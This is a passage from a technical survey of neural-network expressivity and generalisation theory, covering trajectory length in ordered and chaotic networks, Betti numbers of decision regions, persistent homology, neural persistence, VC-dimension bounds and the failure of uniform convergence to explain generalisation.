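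The exponential growth of trajectory length in ReLU networks with large weights is largely a change of scale. If a network has no biases, scaling up its weights leaves its linear regions unchanged, and a classifier that picks the largest output gives each input the same label as before.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

A saturating activation function such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, cannot simply scale up its outputs. In Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, exponential growth in such networks comes with a real increase in complexity. The paper uses mean-field theory, which replaces the individual neurons of a very wide layer with averages. The layer's pre-activations look like draws from a single Gaussian distribution, and for tanh their variance settles near a fixed value q*, often within four layers.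 The stretch factor is then

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q*·Z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and Z a standard Gaussian number. Each layer multiplies the squared length of a tiny step by χ₁, on average.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where nearby inputs move closer together from layer to layer and a curve contracts towards a point. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart. Larger weights push a network towards chaos, while biases push it towards order because they add the same number for every input. For ReLU, the slope is 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2. He initialisation gives exactly 1, the boundary between the phases, which agrees with the result that lengths hardly change.

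Poole and colleagues tested the theory by sending a circle through tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. Their usual chaotic setting had σ_w = 4 and biases with a standard deviation of 0.3. For these values the formula gives χ₁ ≈ 2.4, so the circle's image lengthens by a factor of about 1.5 per layer and about 75 over ten layers. Every neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, so the curve has to keep turning to fit.

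To measure this turning, they added up how far the curve's direction rotates along its whole length. For a circle the total is 2π. Magnifying a circle doesn't change the total, because the curvature falls by the same factor as the length rises. In a chaotic network, stretching also reduces the existing curvature, but the bend in the tanh function adds new curvature at each layer:

(new curvature)² = 3χ₂/χ₁² + (old curvature)²/χ₁,

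where χ₂ is the same kind of average as χ₁ with the second derivative φ″ in place of φ′, and the curvatures are scaled to remove the effect of width. The curvature therefore levels off while the length keeps growing, and the total turning grows exponentially with depth. The simulations matched these predictions.

A single hidden layer cannot do the same. As the input goes once round the circle, each tanh neuron's output rises and falls at most once, so it moves by at most 4 in total. With N neurons, the curve's length is at most 4N, whatever the weights. Poole and colleagues divide lengths by √N before comparing networks, because a wider layer has more coordinates that add to the length. After this division, the limit for a single layer is 4√N, whereas with random weights in the chaotic phase the length grows exponentially with depth. This comparison doesn't extend to ReLU, whose output has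 no upper limit.

### Length, neuron switches and regions

Raghu and colleagues linked length to linear regions through transitions, the points where a neuron moves from one linear piece of its activation function to another. A straight line never re-enters an activation region it has left, because the regions are convex. The number of activation patterns along the line is therefore one more than the number of points where some neuron switches.

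The proof that transitions grow with depth at the same rate as length covers only one kind of network. Its activation function is "hard tanh", which equals z between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Its weights are so large that nearly every neuron sits at −1 or 1 and flips quickly between them. If there are no biases and the weight from one neuron in the layer below outweighs the sum of all the others, the neuron above is certain to flip when that one does. When the layer below has k neurons, the probability of this is about 2/(π√k) for each of them. Summed over all k neurons, this means that each neuron flips about 0.64·√k times as often as a neuron in the previous layer, or 6.4 times as often in layers of 100. In experiments, transitions in hard-tanh networks also rose in proportion to length outside this extreme case.

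ReLU networks can have either great length or many regions without the other. Two functions of one input show this:

- The function 1,000·x stretches every curve a thousandfold and has one linear region.
- Let s be the tent applied 20 times, a sawtooth with 1,048,576 pieces between 0 and 1 and slopes of ±2²⁰. The function x + s(x)/(100·2²⁰) has just as many pieces, with slopes alternating between 1.01 and 0.99. It rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its length distortion is exactly 1.

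A network with 20 hidden layers of three neurons each can compute the second function. In each layer, two neurons compute the tent and one carries x forward. In the plain sawtooth, length and the number of pieces grow together, so the two measures look more closely related than they are.

In random ReLU networks, the average curve length and the average number of linear regions both depend on how steep the network's function is. He initialisation keeps this steepness from growing with depth, which limits both averages.

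### What trajectory length was meant to explain

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues drew two practical conclusions from exponential growth. The first was that layers nearer the input matter more, because a disturbance there has more layers in which to grow. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and added noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of size 0.25 cut accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by barely two when added to the fifth.

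The corrected theory predicts no such amplification in a freshly initialised He network. Raghu and colleagues were surprised that curve length did not grow exponentially at first in their CIFAR-10 network, which had σ_w² = 2. During training, however, the network's weights grew in every layer, and curves began to lengthen exponentially with depth. Curves also lengthened in a network trained on MNIST. The noise results came from a trained network, so exponential stretching may explain them. This doesn't conflict with Hanin and colleagues' theorem, which covers only the start of training.

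A second experiment fits the explanation less well. Raghu and colleagues froze all but one layer of a random network and trained that layer on MNIST. Accuracy was higher when the trained layer was closer to the input. But this network used hard tanh with σ_w² = 1 and 100 neurons per layer, and their upper bound limits the curve's growth in such a network to 0.5% per layer. Stretching in the frozen layers is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, training a lower layer also mostly gave higher accuracy, though accuracy on new data remained low.

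Their second conclusion was that limiting length should help training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using averages over a batch of examples, reduced trajectory length in their CIFAR-10 network. They replaced it with "trajectory regularisation", a layer that adds a penalty of

λ · (current length / original length)

to the training error, usually scaled down by a factor of 100. They measured the length along straight lines between neighbouring examples in a batch. The method matched the accuracy of batch normalisation, and both did considerably better than a network without either, although trajectory regularisation took slightly longer to train. However, the new layer also multiplied its outputs by λ, which the network learned. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from the length penalty or from this rescaling, and it covered one architecture on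 one dataset.

Later research indirectly supports the idea that successful training avoids unnecessary stretching. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022), a large ReLU network learned to fit ten points on a parabola. Its function grew more complex during training, but at each level of training error its arc length seemed to be as small as possible. The paper also presents evidence that common training techniques keep down a related quantity, which is based on the squared size of the function's derivatives and is similar to the Jacobian norm. These results describe ordinary training, so they don't show that an explicit length penalty would improve it.

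Other researchers have continued to use length and curvature to measure expressivity. *Not All Lotteries Are Made Equal* (2022) tracks trajectory length while removing weights from image classifiers, and repeats the claim that it grows exponentially with depth. *Dextr* (2025) uses the curvature of a circle's image as part of a score for ranking untrained architectures. *Task-specific programming of chaos in neural circuits* (2026) applies Poole and colleagues' total turning to echo state networks, which repeatedly feed their own activity back into themselves. Total turning was substantially lower in the ordered and regular phases than in other phases. Total turning suits such comparisons better than length because it stays the same when all the outputs are multiplied by a constant.

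## Betti numbers: counting the components and holes of a decision region

Linear regions and curve lengths describe the function that a network computes. In a classifier, that function determines the decision regions, and Betti numbers describe the shape of those regions by counting their separate parts and holes. Betti numbers come from topology, the study of properties that survive bending and stretching but not tearing or gluing.

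### Discs, rings and spheres

β0 counts the connected components of a shape, β1 counts the holes or tunnels that a loop can go round, and β2 counts enclosed cavities.

| Shape | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate discs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surface of a doughnut | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A hollow sphere has no tunnel, because any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point without leaving the surface. On the surface of a doughnut, a loop around the central hole cannot shrink to a point, and neither can a loop around the tube.

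To calculate Betti numbers, mathematicians build the shape from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A matrix ∂_k records which pieces of dimension k − 1 form the boundary of each piece of dimension k. Then

β_k = (number of k-dimensional pieces) − rank(∂_k) − rank(∂_{k+1}),

with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. An empty triangle has three points and three edges, and ∂₁ has rank 2, so β0 = 3 − 2 = 1 and β1 = 3 − 2 = 1. Filling in the triangle gives ∂₂ a rank of 1, which lowers β1 to 0.

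For a classifier with a single output f and a threshold of zero, the shape is the set of inputs x where f(x) ≥ 0. If the inputs have d coordinates, only β0 to β_{d−1} can differ from zero. For the tent with a threshold of 1/2, the region with label 1 has one component (β0 = 1) and the region with label 0 has two (β0 = 2).

### Shallow and deep networks with smooth neurons

In *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*, Bianchini and Scarselli (2014) introduced Betti numbers as a measure of what a network can express. They summed all the Betti numbers of a decision region and asked how large the sum can be. Their networks used smooth activation functions, not ReLU. In the table, n is the number of inputs, h the number of hidden neurons and l the number of hidden layers. A sigmoid is any increasing function that levels off at both ends.

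| Network | Largest possible total |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, arctan | at most of order (n + h)^(n+2) |
| One hidden layer, any sigmoid | at least about ((h − 1)/(2n))^n |
| l hidden layers of two neurons, any sigmoid | at least 2^(l−1) + 1 |

For a fixed number of inputs, the total for a single arctan layer grows only polynomially in h. The deep networks have h = 2l neurons, so their total grows at least as fast as 2^(h/2). For example, with one input and 40 arctan neurons, a single layer can label at most 40 separate intervals positive, while 20 layers of two neurons can label 524,289.

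The deep networks get their components by folding. The map t(x, y) = (1 − 2x², 1 − 2y²) sends each quarter of the square [−1, 1]² onto the whole square. The function g(x, y) = 1 − x² − y² is positive on one disc. Applying t once before g gives four positive patches, one in each quarter. Applying t twice gives 16 patches, and three times gives 64.

Bianchini and Scarselli could not prove a polynomial limit for a single layer of tanh neurons. They traced the difficulty to an unsolved problem about how many solutions a system of polynomial equations can have. *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (Gharesifard, 2026) derives limits on the total Betti number that depend only on the architecture and hold for all weights. These limits apply to activation functions that satisfy a Riccati-type differential equation, such as tanh, whose slope is 1 − tanh².

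### From experiments to a theorem for ReLU

The sum of the Betti numbers does not separate components from holes, so Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, looked at β0 (components) and β1 (holes) individually, using ReLU networks with two inputs. They drew datasets of 5,000 points from shapes made of discs and rings, from one component up to 30 components with 30 holes. They trained networks with one to six layers and up to 500 neurons in the first layer, training each architecture from 100 random initializations.

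No run learned the shape when the first layer was below a certain width, and more complicated shapes needed wider layers. Three-layer networks, for example, failed on a shape with two components and one hole when the first layer had fewer than four neurons. The largest β0 observed after training grew in proportion to the width in networks with one hidden layer, and faster in deeper networks. Guss and Salakhutdinov conjectured that the maximum β0 of a network with ℓ layers grows at least like h^ℓ, where h is the width of the first layer. They also inferred that the maximum β1 approaches 2, the number of inputs, as depth increases.

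Training runs are much better evidence for the conjecture than for the ceiling on β1. If a trained network's decision region has ten components, the maximum number of components is at least ten, but a failure to learn ten holes may only mean that gradient descent did not find the right weights.

Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved the conjecture, and their construction also rules out the ceiling. With two inputs, it works as follows:

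1. All hidden layers except the last fold the unit square with the zigzags of Montúfar and colleagues. They divide it into M × M small squares and map each one onto the whole unit square.
2. The last hidden layer draws diagonal bands around one corner of the unit square. The output is alternately positive and negative from one band to the next.
3. Each small square contains a mirrored copy of the bands. Where four small squares meet at the right kind of corner, four quarter-bands join into a diamond-shaped ring.

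Each ring with negative output is a component with one hole. Only half a ring fits at the edge of the unit square, and this half ring adds a component but no hole.

Three folding layers of eight neurons each fold each coordinate 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times, and five more neurons can produce one negative band around each centre. There are 32 × 31 = 992 centres inside the unit square and 64 on its edge. With 29 neurons, the negative region within the square therefore has 1,056 components (β0) and 992 holes (β1).

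With more inputs, Ergen and Grillo add hollow shells one dimension at a time, so that all the Betti numbers can grow exponentially with depth. If the depth is fixed, each Betti number grows at most polynomially with the width. Two hidden layers can reach any required Betti numbers if they are wide enough. As with Montúfar and colleagues' region counts, small changes to the weights do not alter the topology, but it may still be unlikely in a random network.

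### Components cannot outnumber activation regions

Betti numbers have a simple link to region counts. Let S be the set of inputs where a ReLU network's output f is positive.

1. Each activation region is convex, and f is affine on it.
2. The part of the region where f is positive is therefore empty, the whole region, or the region cut by a flat boundary. In each case it is convex, so it is in one piece and lies within a single component of S.
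3. Every component of S contains at least one input, which belongs to some activation region. By step 2, two components cannot share a region.

S therefore has at most as many components as the network has activation regions. The proof depends on the activation regions being convex, because a straight cut through a U-shaped region can leave two separate pieces.

Together with Zaslavsky's formula, this proves that depth helps. A single layer of 29 neurons with two inputs makes at most 436 regions, so it cannot produce the 1,056 components above. With ten folding layers instead of three, 85 neurons produce about 275 billion components, and a single layer would need more than 741,000 neurons to produce that many.

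The converse fails, since a function with many linear regions can have a simple decision region. The tent map applied 20 times has 1,048,576 linear pieces and is above 1/2 on 524,288 separate intervals. Adding 1 to this function keeps the same number of pieces but raises it above 1/2 everywhere, so the decision region has only one component. The number of linear regions therefore gives an upper bound on β0, but the actual value may be far lower.

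### Random networks have simple boundaries

Masden's algorithm, which reconstructs how a network's regions fit together, also gives the exact topology of the decision boundary, the set where f = 0. Masden applied it to 50 random networks of each architecture, all with one or two hidden layers and standard normal weights and biases. The table shows the average numbers of bounded and unbounded components of the decision boundary.

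| Inputs | Hidden layers | Unbounded components | Bounded components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one of 15 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 2 | two of 15 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 4 | one of 15 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| 4 | two of 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 4 | two of 8 | 1.84 | 0.04 |

With two inputs and two layers of 15 neurons, the decision boundary of a random network has one component on average. With Ergen and Grillo's weights, the same architecture has a decision region with 72 components inside the unit square. As with linear regions, the typical value is far below the maximum.

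Masden concludes that depth affects topology more than width does. The largest number of unbounded components was 12 with two hidden layers and 3 with one. But networks of both depths most often had one unbounded component, and with four inputs, two layers of five neurons had fewer components on average than one layer of 15. The networks were also very small and untrained.

### How layers change the shape of data

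Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, examined trained networks in a different way. Instead of measuring the decision region, they followed each class of data through the layers and estimated its Betti numbers after each one. They began with three artificial tasks, each with two classes that no flat boundary can separate:

- nine discs that sit in the holes of a larger disc;
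- nine pairs of interlocked solid rings;
- nine nests, each with a ball inside a hollow sphere inside a larger hollow sphere.

They trained networks with up to ten layers, most of them 15 neurons wide, using ReLU, leaky ReLU or tanh. For each architecture they collected at least 30 networks that classified every training point correctly and had an error of about 0.01% on new points.

In nearly all of these networks, each class ended up as one component with no holes. Betti numbers fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, where they sometimes rose from one layer to the next. The loops of the interlocked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, most of the drop in Betti numbers happened in the last layers. In a ReLU network with only three neurons per layer, trained to find five discs in a square, the discs formed 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 components after layers 2 to 8.

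ReLU can change topology because it maps many inputs to the same output. For example, the fold (|x|, |y|) can lay four separate discs, one in each quadrant, on top of one another. Tanh never maps two inputs to the same output, so a tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix cannot change topology. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the changes they saw with tanh to rounding in computer arithmetic. Another possible cause is the final layer, which reduces 15 numbers to two and can therefore merge points under any activation function. The changes could also come from estimating topology from samples, which treats two clusters as one when they come close enough, even if they never touch.

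The experiments show how successful networks transform these data, but not whether simpler topology makes a network generalise better. Naitzat and colleagues kept only networks with almost no errors, so they had no poor networks for comparison.

Complicated shapes can also be easy to classify. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, repeats an observation by Petri and Leitão that a plane can separate two doughnuts. The difficulty of a task depends on how the classes are entangled, which the Betti numbers of each class alone do not measure.

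Beshkov proposes measuring the shape of a network's set of outputs, which also makes sense for tasks without classes, such as predicting a number. Take one input x and the two outputs

max(0, 1 − |x − 1/2|) and max(0, 1 − |x + 1/2|).

As x goes from −1.5 to 1.5, the output moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), so the network bends a straight line into a closed triangle with β1 = 1. Applying the same idea to each of two inputs gives a network with eight hidden neurons and four outputs that can turn a flat square into a surface with the Betti numbers of a doughnut. These results give network sizes that are large enough to produce such shapes. Beshkov conjectures that much smaller networks can produce spheres.

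### Why correct topology does not mean correct labels

Betti numbers count components and holes regardless of their size. Suppose a classifier labels every point of the unit square correctly, and then a change to its weights flips the label inside a million separate discs, each with a radius of one millionth. The discs add a million components to one decision region and a million holes to the other, but they cover about 0.0003% of the square, so the test error barely changes.

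Betti numbers also don't depend on a region's position. If the true region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin and the classifier's region is the same disc shifted three units to the right, both have β0 = 1 and β1 = 0, but the classifier mislabels every point in the true disc.

Guss and Salakhutdinov prove that a classifier whose decision region has the wrong topology must misclassify some points. Their theorem sets no lower limit on how many, and the tiny discs show that the share of misclassified points can be negligible. The theorem can still rule out architectures that cannot produce the right topology, provided the true topology is known and small errors matter.

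The Betti numbers can depend on whether the decision region contains the points where the function is greater than zero or those where it is at least zero. In Bianchini and Scarselli's folding example, the function is positive on four separate patches, so the strict inequality gives β0 = 4. Neighboring patches meet at single points where the function is zero. Bianchini and Scarselli's definition includes those points, which join the patches into one ring with β0 = 1 and β1 = 1.

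For networks with many inputs, computing the exact topology of a decision region is infeasible. Researchers instead count components on flat slices through the input space or estimate Betti numbers from a sample of points. They have also tested whether the counts on slices predict test error.

### Persistent homology

Estimating Betti numbers from a sample requires choosing a distance scale, because a set of 1,000 separate points has 1,000 components and no holes. To recover the shape the points were sampled from, analysts join points that are closer than some distance r and fill in a triangle whenever all three of its corners are joined. The shape breaks into extra components if r is too small, and its holes fill up if r is too large.

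Persistent homology increases r from zero and records when each component or hole appears and disappears, so r does not have to be chosen in advance. For example, twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 start as twelve components. At r = 0.52 neighbouring points join, leaving one component and one loop. The loop lasts until r = 1.73, when triangles reach across the centre and fill it. Features that last over such a wide range probably belong to the underlying shape, while short-lived ones are more likely to be noise or sampling accidents.

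Naitzat and colleagues knew the correct Betti numbers for their artificial data, so they could choose a scale that reproduced them. They could not check the scale this way for real data. For MNIST images of the digit 0, each reduced from 784 numbers to 50, the sum of β0, β1 and β2 depended heavily on the scale. The networks in the table had ten layers of ten neurons and learned to separate zeros from other digits.

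| Scale | Input | ReLU, layer 5 | ReLU, layer 10 | tanh, layer 5 | tanh, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 525 | 6 | 1 | 145 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At the smallest scale, both networks greatly simplify the data. At the largest, the data start out simple and the tanh network makes them slightly more complicated. For these images, the finding that networks simplify topology therefore depends on the scale, although the ReLU network ends with a simpler shape than the tanh network at all three scales.

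Persistent homology shows how an estimate changes with scale, but researchers still have to choose a cut-off for how long a feature must last to count. Guss and Salakhutdinov used persistent homology to estimate how wide a network must be for a given dataset. When their method failed, the result depended strongly on this cut-off.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, reduced to three dimensions, the joined-up shape had more than 20 million pieces. Persistent homology still cannot show where a shape is, since moving a disc three units to the right leaves all of its features unchanged.

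### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, applied persistent homology to a network's weights instead of its data or decision regions. They treat each layer as a graph whose edges are the connections between neurons:

1. Divide the absolute value of every weight by the largest absolute weight in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Start with the layer's neurons unconnected, so that each is a component of its own.
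3. Add the connections from strongest to weakest. Whenever a connection of strength w joins two components, record 1 − w.
4. Square the recorded numbers, add them up and take the square root.

Suppose a layer connects neurons a and b to neurons c and d, with strengths of 1 for a–c, 0.8 for b–c, 0.5 for a–d and 0.1 for b–d. The first three connections each join two components and contribute one minus their strength, which gives 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The last one joins neurons that are already connected, so it adds nothing. The layer's neural persistence is √(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.54. To compare networks of different sizes, Rieck and colleagues divide each layer's value by its theoretical maximum and average over the layers.

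On MNIST, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 650 neurons, 50 times for each setting. Neural persistence was higher with batch normalisation than without it, and higher still with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Test accuracy followed the same order.

Rieck and colleagues also used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. The usual method sets some data aside and stops when the error on them no longer improves. Their rule stops when neural persistence no longer rises, so it requires no extra data. They compared the two rules on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, under 625 combinations of settings. On average, their rule stopped about half an epoch earlier and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. A simpler rule based on the overall size of the weights never stopped training. They found that their method still needed work for convolutional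 layers.

Neural persistence does not measure the topology of a decision region, because its formula leaves out the biases and the signs of the weights. Changing either can reshape the region without affecting neural persistence. Conversely, in a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged but generally changes neural persistence.

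## From counting to learning theory: VC dimension and generalisation bounds

Region counts, curve lengths and Betti numbers describe either a single function or the most complicated function an architecture can compute. Learning theorists instead count the ways a whole class of classifiers can label a given set of points. Unlike the number of linear regions, this count appears in a theorem that bounds the generalisation gap.

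### Shattering points with half-planes

A half-plane classifier draws a straight line and labels one side 1 and the other 0. If three points don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side, so half-planes can produce all eight labellings. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way.

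Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line separates it from all three. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line puts two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it can shatter, so it is 3 for half-planes. For half-spaces with d inputs, it is d + 1. If a class can shatter sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

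The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can give to m points. For half-planes it is m² − m + 2, which is 8 for three points and 14 for four. The growth function doubles with each new point up to the VC dimension D. Beyond D it grows only polynomially and is at most (em/D)^D.

In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this count into a bound. Draw m training examples at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a generalisation gap of at most

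√( (8/m) · ln(4·Π(2m)/δ) ).

The proof compares the m training examples with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only the labels a classifier gives these 2m points matter, so even an infinite class reduces to a finite number of cases. For half-planes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 14 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 1.6 with a million.

This property is called uniform convergence because the training error is close to the true error for all classifiers in the class at once. It therefore holds for any training method and any source of data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a class of two-label classifiers has this property if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

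### Counting cells of weight space

The figure of 14 labellings comes from counting regions of the parameter space rather than the input space. A half-plane classifier has three parameters and labels the point (x, y) 1 if w₁x + w₂y + b is positive. For a given point, this condition is linear in w₁, w₂ and b, so the point cuts the three-dimensional parameter space along a plane through the origin. Four points, no three on a line, give four such planes, which divide the space into 14 cells. All the classifiers in one cell give the four points the same labels.

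Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, used the same idea for networks with W weights and biases in L layers, counting the output layer. For ReLU networks the argument runs as follows:

1. Fix m inputs and treat the W parameters as variables. Each first-layer pre-activation, at each input, is an affine function of the parameters.
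2. Divide the parameter space into cells according to the signs of all these functions. Within a cell, every first-layer neuron is either on or off at each of the m inputs, whatever the exact weights.
3. Within such a cell, each second-layer pre-activation is a polynomial of degree 2, because it multiplies second-layer weights by first-layer weights. The signs of these polynomials divide the cell further.
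4. Repeat this for each layer. In layer i the polynomials have degree i. After the last hidden layer, the network's output at each input is a polynomial of degree L, and its sign gives the label.

A lemma due to Warren limits the number of cells at each step. If q polynomials of degree t share v variables, and q is at least v, their signs can form at most 2·(2eqt/v)^v combinations. Multiplying the limits for all layers gives

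Π(m) ≤ the product over i = 1, …, L of 2·(2e·m·kᵢ·i/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ,

where kᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i and Wᵢ the number of parameters up to and including that layer. For a fixed network, this limit grows only like a power of m, whereas shattering m points requires 2^m labellings. Beyond some m the network can no longer keep up, and solving for that point gives a VC dimension of at most order W·L·log W.

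A parameter near the input appears in the polynomials of every later layer, so it adds more to the bound than one near the output. In networks whose neurons output only a few fixed values, the polynomials do not gain degree from layer to layer, and the VC dimension is of order W·log W regardless of depth.

Bartlett and colleagues also built networks that nearly reach the upper bound. Each of n weights stores the labels of m points in its binary digits. The first layer selects one of these weights, and the later layers read its digits a few at a time until they reach the right one. Extra depth lets a network read more digits per weight. The largest VC dimension for given W and L is therefore at least of order W·L·log(W/L), which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor unless L is almost as large as W.

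The two kinds of region are easy to confuse. Linear regions divide the input space of a network whose weights are fixed, while the regions used to bound the VC dimension divide the space of weights for a fixed set of inputs. The resulting numbers can differ greatly. The network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons has at least 44 million linear regions for some choice of weights, but with its 2,241 parameters, the explicit version of Bartlett and colleagues' formula limits its VC dimension to about 82,000.

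### Why the number of pieces does not determine capacity

The tent applied 20 times is a function with 1,048,576 pieces. A class that contains only this function cannot give any point two different labels, so its VC dimension is 0. Since nobody chose the function to fit the data, its training error on 10,000 random examples will, with 95% probability, be within 1.4 percentage points of its true error, even if both are high.

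The opposite case is the class of functions sign(sin(ωx)), which has a single parameter ω and an infinite VC dimension. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, up to n decimal places. For any labelling, set

ω = π·(1 + the sum of 10^i over all i for which the i-th point should be negative).

Suppose we want the sine to be positive at the first point, 0.1, and negative at the next two, 0.01 and 0.001. We set ω = π·(1 + 100 + 1,000) = 1,101π. At 0.1 the angle is 110.1π, just past an even multiple of π, so the sine is positive. At 0.01 and 0.001 the angles are 11.01π and 1.101π, just past odd multiples of π, so the sine is negative. The same method works for any number of points. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the sine family to show that the number of parameters need not reflect how flexibly a class can fit data.

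A limit on the number of pieces restricts capacity if it applies to every function in the class. Since each straight piece crosses the threshold at most once, a class of continuous functions of one input with at most s pieces has a VC dimension of at most s + 1. But a large number of pieces implies nothing about capacity, because it doesn't show how many functions the class contains.

### An ordinary image classifier

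In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each and 1,735,178 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. If the network had a single yes-or-no output, such as "cat" or "not a cat", its VC dimension would be at most about 116 million by Bartlett and colleagues' formula.

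With a VC dimension that high, the generalisation bound would fall below 100% only with about five billion training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so the bound places no limit on the test error.

This calculation alone is not conclusive, because 116 million is only an upper limit on the network's capacity. The actual capacity could be much smaller if the limit is loose or if gradient descent reaches only a small part of the class. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such networks do have a much smaller capacity.

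### Networks that fit random labels

They replaced every label in the training set with a random one and trained the same networks with the same settings. A random label is unrelated to its image, so a network can only memorise it. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

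| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 |
| Three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 |
| One layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, and the other two are fully connected. Memorising random labels took longer than learning the true ones by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network memorised 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes. The fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 had at least 24 parameters per image, while the small network that failed on 5,000 random points in the plane had less than one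 parameter per point.

A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must hold for random labels as well as true ones. With random labels, Inception has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90%, so any such bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points. The bound can't explain why the gap is only 14 points with the true labels. It also can't explain the differences between architectures. Inception is much deeper than the network with three layers of 512 units and has nearly as many parameters, so its W·L·log W is larger, yet its test accuracy is 33 points higher.

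The same objection applies to Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure of capacity. It measures how closely, on average, the best function in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the actual training inputs. If a class can match nearly all random labels, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1, the highest possible value, and the resulting bound is trivial.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n training points with d inputs. They project the points onto a line on which no two coincide, place one neuron's kink just before each point, and set the output weights from left to right. Each new weight corrects the value at the next point without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes about 102,000 weights, 6% of the number in the network with three layers of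 512.

Inception generalises well without data augmentation or weight decay, reaching 85.75% test accuracy compared with 89.05% when trained with both. Restricting the networks during training therefore doesn't account for the small gap.

### Bounds based on the size of the weights

One reply is that bounds should depend on the network that training actually finds, not on everything the architecture could compute. If a network fits the data with small weights, one can apply uniform convergence to the much smaller class of networks with small weights. A typical bound of this kind on the gap is, up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

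(B·L·√h)/(γ·√m) · (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖) · √( Σ ‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖²_F / ‖Wₖ‖² ).

Here B is the largest length of an input vector, h is the width of the layers, and γ is the margin, the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the largest other output. The matrix Wₖ contains the trained weights of layer k, and Zₖ contains their starting values. The norm ‖Wₖ‖ is the largest factor by which Wₖ can stretch a vector, so the product of these norms limits how much the whole network can stretch a curve. The last factor measures how far the weights have moved during training, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

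Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, calculated such bounds for ReLU networks with five layers of width 1,024, trained on different numbers of MNIST images. They updated the weights after every image and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images m grew, the test error fell like m^−0.43. But the weights had to move further to fit more images, and the product of the norms grew roughly in proportion to m, so the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data made the test error about 2.7 times smaller and the bounds nearly five times larger. The bounds scaled better with m when each update used a larger batch of images.

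### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether uniform convergence could give a useful bound with a better choice of class. They took the smallest class that could work, containing only the classifiers that the training method produces on typical datasets, and found examples where even this class gives a useless bound.

In the simplest example, each input consists of a short signal that determines the label and a very long vector of random noise. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each training example, so the noise from every example ends up in its weights. On a training example with label +1, the signal contributes about 4 to the output, and the example's own noise contributes about 32 because it matches noise stored in the weights. The noise in a new example has no such match and contributes almost nothing,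 so the signal determines the sign of the output and the classifier is nearly always right.

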